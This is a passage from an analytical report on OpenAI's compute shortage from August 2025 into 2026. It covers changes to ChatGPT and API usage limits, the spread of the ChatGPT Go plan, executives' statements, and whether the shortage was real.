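Altman told developers that the shortage should ease as the fleet grew. OpenAI loosened several limits between August 2025 and January 2026, but the largest changes came within a month of his post, before the new sites at Abilene and Atlanta had opened. The company still described itself as short of compute when the five months ended.

### ChatGPT subscribers

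Altman's first priority was to give existing subscribers more total usage than they had before GPT-5. OpenAI publishes the limits on each plan but not how much people use, so outsiders can only compare the limits.

Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers could send 100 messages a week to o3, a large reasoning model, according to an OpenAI help page. They could also send 300 a day to the smaller o4-mini and 100 a day to o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, for a total of 2,900 reasoning messages a week. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) reported that when GPT-5 launched, subscribers who selected its reasoning mode, GPT-5 Thinking, got only 200 messages a week. Many complained, and on 10 August Altman promised that all limits would "shortly be higher than they were before gpt-5", in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus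 subscribers will have increased rate limit* (2025).

OpenAI kept that promise on the day of the pledge. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* for 12 August, it raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week, with more available on a smaller model after that. All 3,000 were for the main reasoning model, whereas most of the old total of 2,900 were for small ones. The limit on ordinary messages also doubled, from 80 to 160 every three hours. PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* described the new limit as twice the allowance for earlier models.

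The higher limits probably required much less computing from OpenAI than if everyone had used them fully, because few people send about 430 reasoning messages a day, which is what 3,000 a week allows.

Neither limit appears to have changed as new capacity arrived. Both were unchanged in March 2026, according to Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a comparison of plans based on OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which covers a later model, still lists a limit of 160 messages every three hours.

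OpenAI did change how long the model reasoned. On 17 September it introduced a setting for thinking time and made the default for Plus shorter than before, though subscribers could switch back. It shortened the default again on 10 January 2026, two days before Altman's deadline. That update also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI said it shortened the defaults because users preferred faster answers, which may well be true. But shorter reasoning also uses less computing power, so a subscriber who sent as many messages in January as in August may have used less of the fleet.

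### Existing API customers

Developers already using the API were the next priority. Altman said they had room to grow by about 30%, but this figure can't be checked because OpenAI has not published its total API capacity.

OpenAI publishes limits on how many tokens each customer can process per minute, which rise in tiers with the amount the customer has spent. On 12 September it raised the GPT-5 limits in four of the five tiers (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*).

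| Tier | Spending to qualify | Tokens per minute before | Tokens per minute after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 30,000 | 500,000 | 17 times |
| 2 | $50 | 450,000 | 1 million | 2.2 times |
| 3 | $100 | 800,000 | 2 million | 2.5 times |
| 4 | $250 | 2 million | 4 million | 2 times |
| 5 | $1,000 | 40 million | 40 million | None |

The old limit for the lowest tier was nearly unusable for some purposes. A developer replying to OpenAI's forum notice, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, wrote that even single calls could fail at 30,000 tokens a minute, and asked for the same increase on other models. The biggest customers gained nothing, but their limit was already high. For comparison, Google's top published tier allowed 8 million tokens a minute on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

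These limits are a poor measure of the fleet's size because each applies to a single customer, and OpenAI presumably never expected all its customers to reach their limits at once. The timing also makes it harder to credit the doubling. On 12 September the Atlanta site was still a month from opening, and Crusoe had not yet announced that the first phase at Abilene was running. Other rented chips could have supplied the capacity, or demand could have eased after the launch rush.

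OpenAI did not raise the limits comparably when it released GPT-5.2 in December. For the first three tiers, the limits listed in *GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, match those of September. Developers paid $1.75 per million input tokens, 40% more than for GPT-5.1, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. The higher price is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a better model can justify a higher price whether or not chips are scarce.

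### The free tier

Free users gained features, but their main message limits stayed the same for months. On 3 September they got projects, which keep related chats and files together, and on 22 October OpenAI moved signed-out ChatGPT users to GPT-5 Instant, the version that answers quickly. In late November it added a shopping assistant and made it nearly unlimited on all plans through the holiday season. When GPT-5 launched, free users could send ten GPT-5 messages every five hours and one GPT-5 Thinking message a day, and Zenken listed the same limits for the newer models of March 2026. OpenAI announced the end of limits on text messages in August 2026, as Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reported.

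On 11 December OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. This switching had helped cause the August surge. Users could still select reasoning from a menu, and OpenAI described the change as a way "to maximize choice". But few people had used the old menu before GPT-5, so the change almost certainly reduced how much free users used reasoning.

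The expansion of ChatGPT Go, however, suggests that OpenAI expected its compute shortage to ease, because offering the plan so widely would otherwise have been reckless. OpenAI launched Go in India on 18 August at 399 rupees a month, with more messages and image generation than the free plan. By 30 October it was on sale in 98 countries, and from 3 November eligible customers in India could get it free for a year.

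### New API demand

No published figure shows how much new API demand OpenAI met. The company has not disclosed how many developers it turned away or how long any of them waited.

The September limits are the closest thing to evidence of how new developers fared. By far the largest increase went to the tier for developers who had spent $5, who are usually new. Small newcomers were therefore allowed much more usage a month after Altman had put them last. A large newcomer would have needed OpenAI to set capacity aside, and there is no evidence of whether it did. API developers also had to wait for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI released it on 15 September in its own coding tool, Codex, but not at first through the API, and gave no reason for the delay.

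### Signs that the shortage lasted

OpenAI's executives kept describing a shortage throughout the five months. In her August interview, Friar spoke of "being constantly undercompute", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Says AI Boom ‘Just Getting Started’* (2025). In September, Altman warned in a post that, because of their cost, some new features that used a lot of computing would go only to subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan or would carry extra fees. BGR's *Sam Altman Teases Mysterious But Expensive ChatGPT Features Coming Soon* quotes the post.

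Pulse, which does research for a user overnight and delivers a summary in the morning, followed on 25 September. OpenAI launched it only for Pro subscribers, and it was still limited to them on 17 December. Only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5, an older model, too, and OpenAI wrote in its release notes that that restriction was "due to GPUs".

On 30 October OpenAI began selling credits to people who had used up their allowance in Codex or in Sora, its video app. OpenAI did not state the size of the allowances in its announcement. Zenken reports a limit of three images a day on the free plan in March 2026.

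On 6 November, Altman wrote that a lack of compute was already forcing OpenAI and its competitors to limit their products and delay features (Malay Mail, 2025). He thought having too little computing power was a more likely danger to the company than having too much, according to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the fullest account of how the company allocated compute. In a December video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he described borrowing compute from research for the image generator that March as "sacrificing the future for the present". That episode predates the pledge, but Brockman also said that demand was still making it hard to launch features and invest in research, and that he did not expect OpenAI ever to get ahead of demand. In 2026 he told the journalist Kim, in *An Interview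 with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the most intense conversations within the company were about who got compute.

The shortage continued into the spring. By April 2026 OpenAI had dropped Sora, partly to free up compute, and had set new daily limits to stop Plus subscribers from running very long sessions, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

### Why a shortage is compatible with a doubling

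A company can double its fleet and still turn away more business than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI could supply 100 units of computing in August while its customers wanted 200. It served half the demand. By January its capacity has doubled to 200 units, but demand has grown 2.5 times, to 500:

- share of demand served in August: 100 / 200 = 50%
- share of demand served in January: 200 / 500 = 40%

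The share of demand being met has fallen by a fifth, and unmet demand has tripled from 100 units to 300, even though customers are getting twice as much computing. Demand could grow to 2.5 times its earlier level without a huge rise in the number of users, if customers sent 25% more requests and each request took twice as much computing. Longer reasoning can easily double the computing per request, and new products such as Sora and Pulse add requests that didn't exist in August.

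Looser limits are just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's engineers halved the computing needed for each answer, the company could serve twice as many answers with the same chips. Friar wrote in January that OpenAI was running high-volume work on cheaper hardware and serving more requests as a result. OpenAI could also have moved chips from research to products, as it did in March 2025. Revenue is also inconclusive because it reflects only the demand that OpenAI managed to serve.

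The experience of users and developers is therefore weak evidence for or against a doubling of the fleet. It is better evidence about Altman's other prediction, that the situation would improve. It improved quickly for small API customers but, according to OpenAI's own executives, not for the company as a whole.

### Whether the shortage was real

OpenAI says more compute would have brought in more customers. Friar wrote that the company "firmly" believed this was true throughout 2023 to 2025, and called compute "the scarcest resource in AI". Brockman said that with ten times the compute, OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue but would not be far off, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*.

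Friar's main evidence, that compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, can't show how much business OpenAI lost because it had too few chips. The two would also rise together if OpenAI rented more chips whenever its revenue grew. Her post lends some support to this explanation, because she wrote that the company commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". She also conceded that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage.

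Sceptics point out that talk of scarcity helps a company that is raising money. *OpenAI Can't Get Enough Compute* (Crouse, 2025) noted that in early August 2025 OpenAI was discussing the sale of about $6 billion in stock at a valuation of around $500 billion. When Altman called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue" that September, he was promoting a planned $100 billion investment by Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. The Decoder also noted that Friar's January post appeared during a large funding round. Gizmodo instead suspected that Brockman's video used a lack of chips as a convenient excuse, because by December many people thought Google had overtaken OpenAI.

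*Starving Genies*, by the programmer Beck, argues more generally that physical shortages can't explain the cuts to usage limits, because AI companies with different chips and data centres all made them at about the same time. Beck thinks the cuts were meant to show investors a path to profit. This is clever but not very convincing, because a jump in demand across the industry would also affect every company at once. Brockman described such a jump in AI-assisted programming after December 2025. One of Beck's readers replied that long automated sessions had been cut more than single requests, as one would expect if computing were scarce.

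OpenAI's actions are more informative than its executives' statements, although some of the actions are ambiguous too. Limiting Pulse to Pro subscribers saved compute, but it also gave people a reason to pay $200 a month. Dropping Sora is harder to explain as a show for investors, because OpenAI had been selling credits for it only months before.
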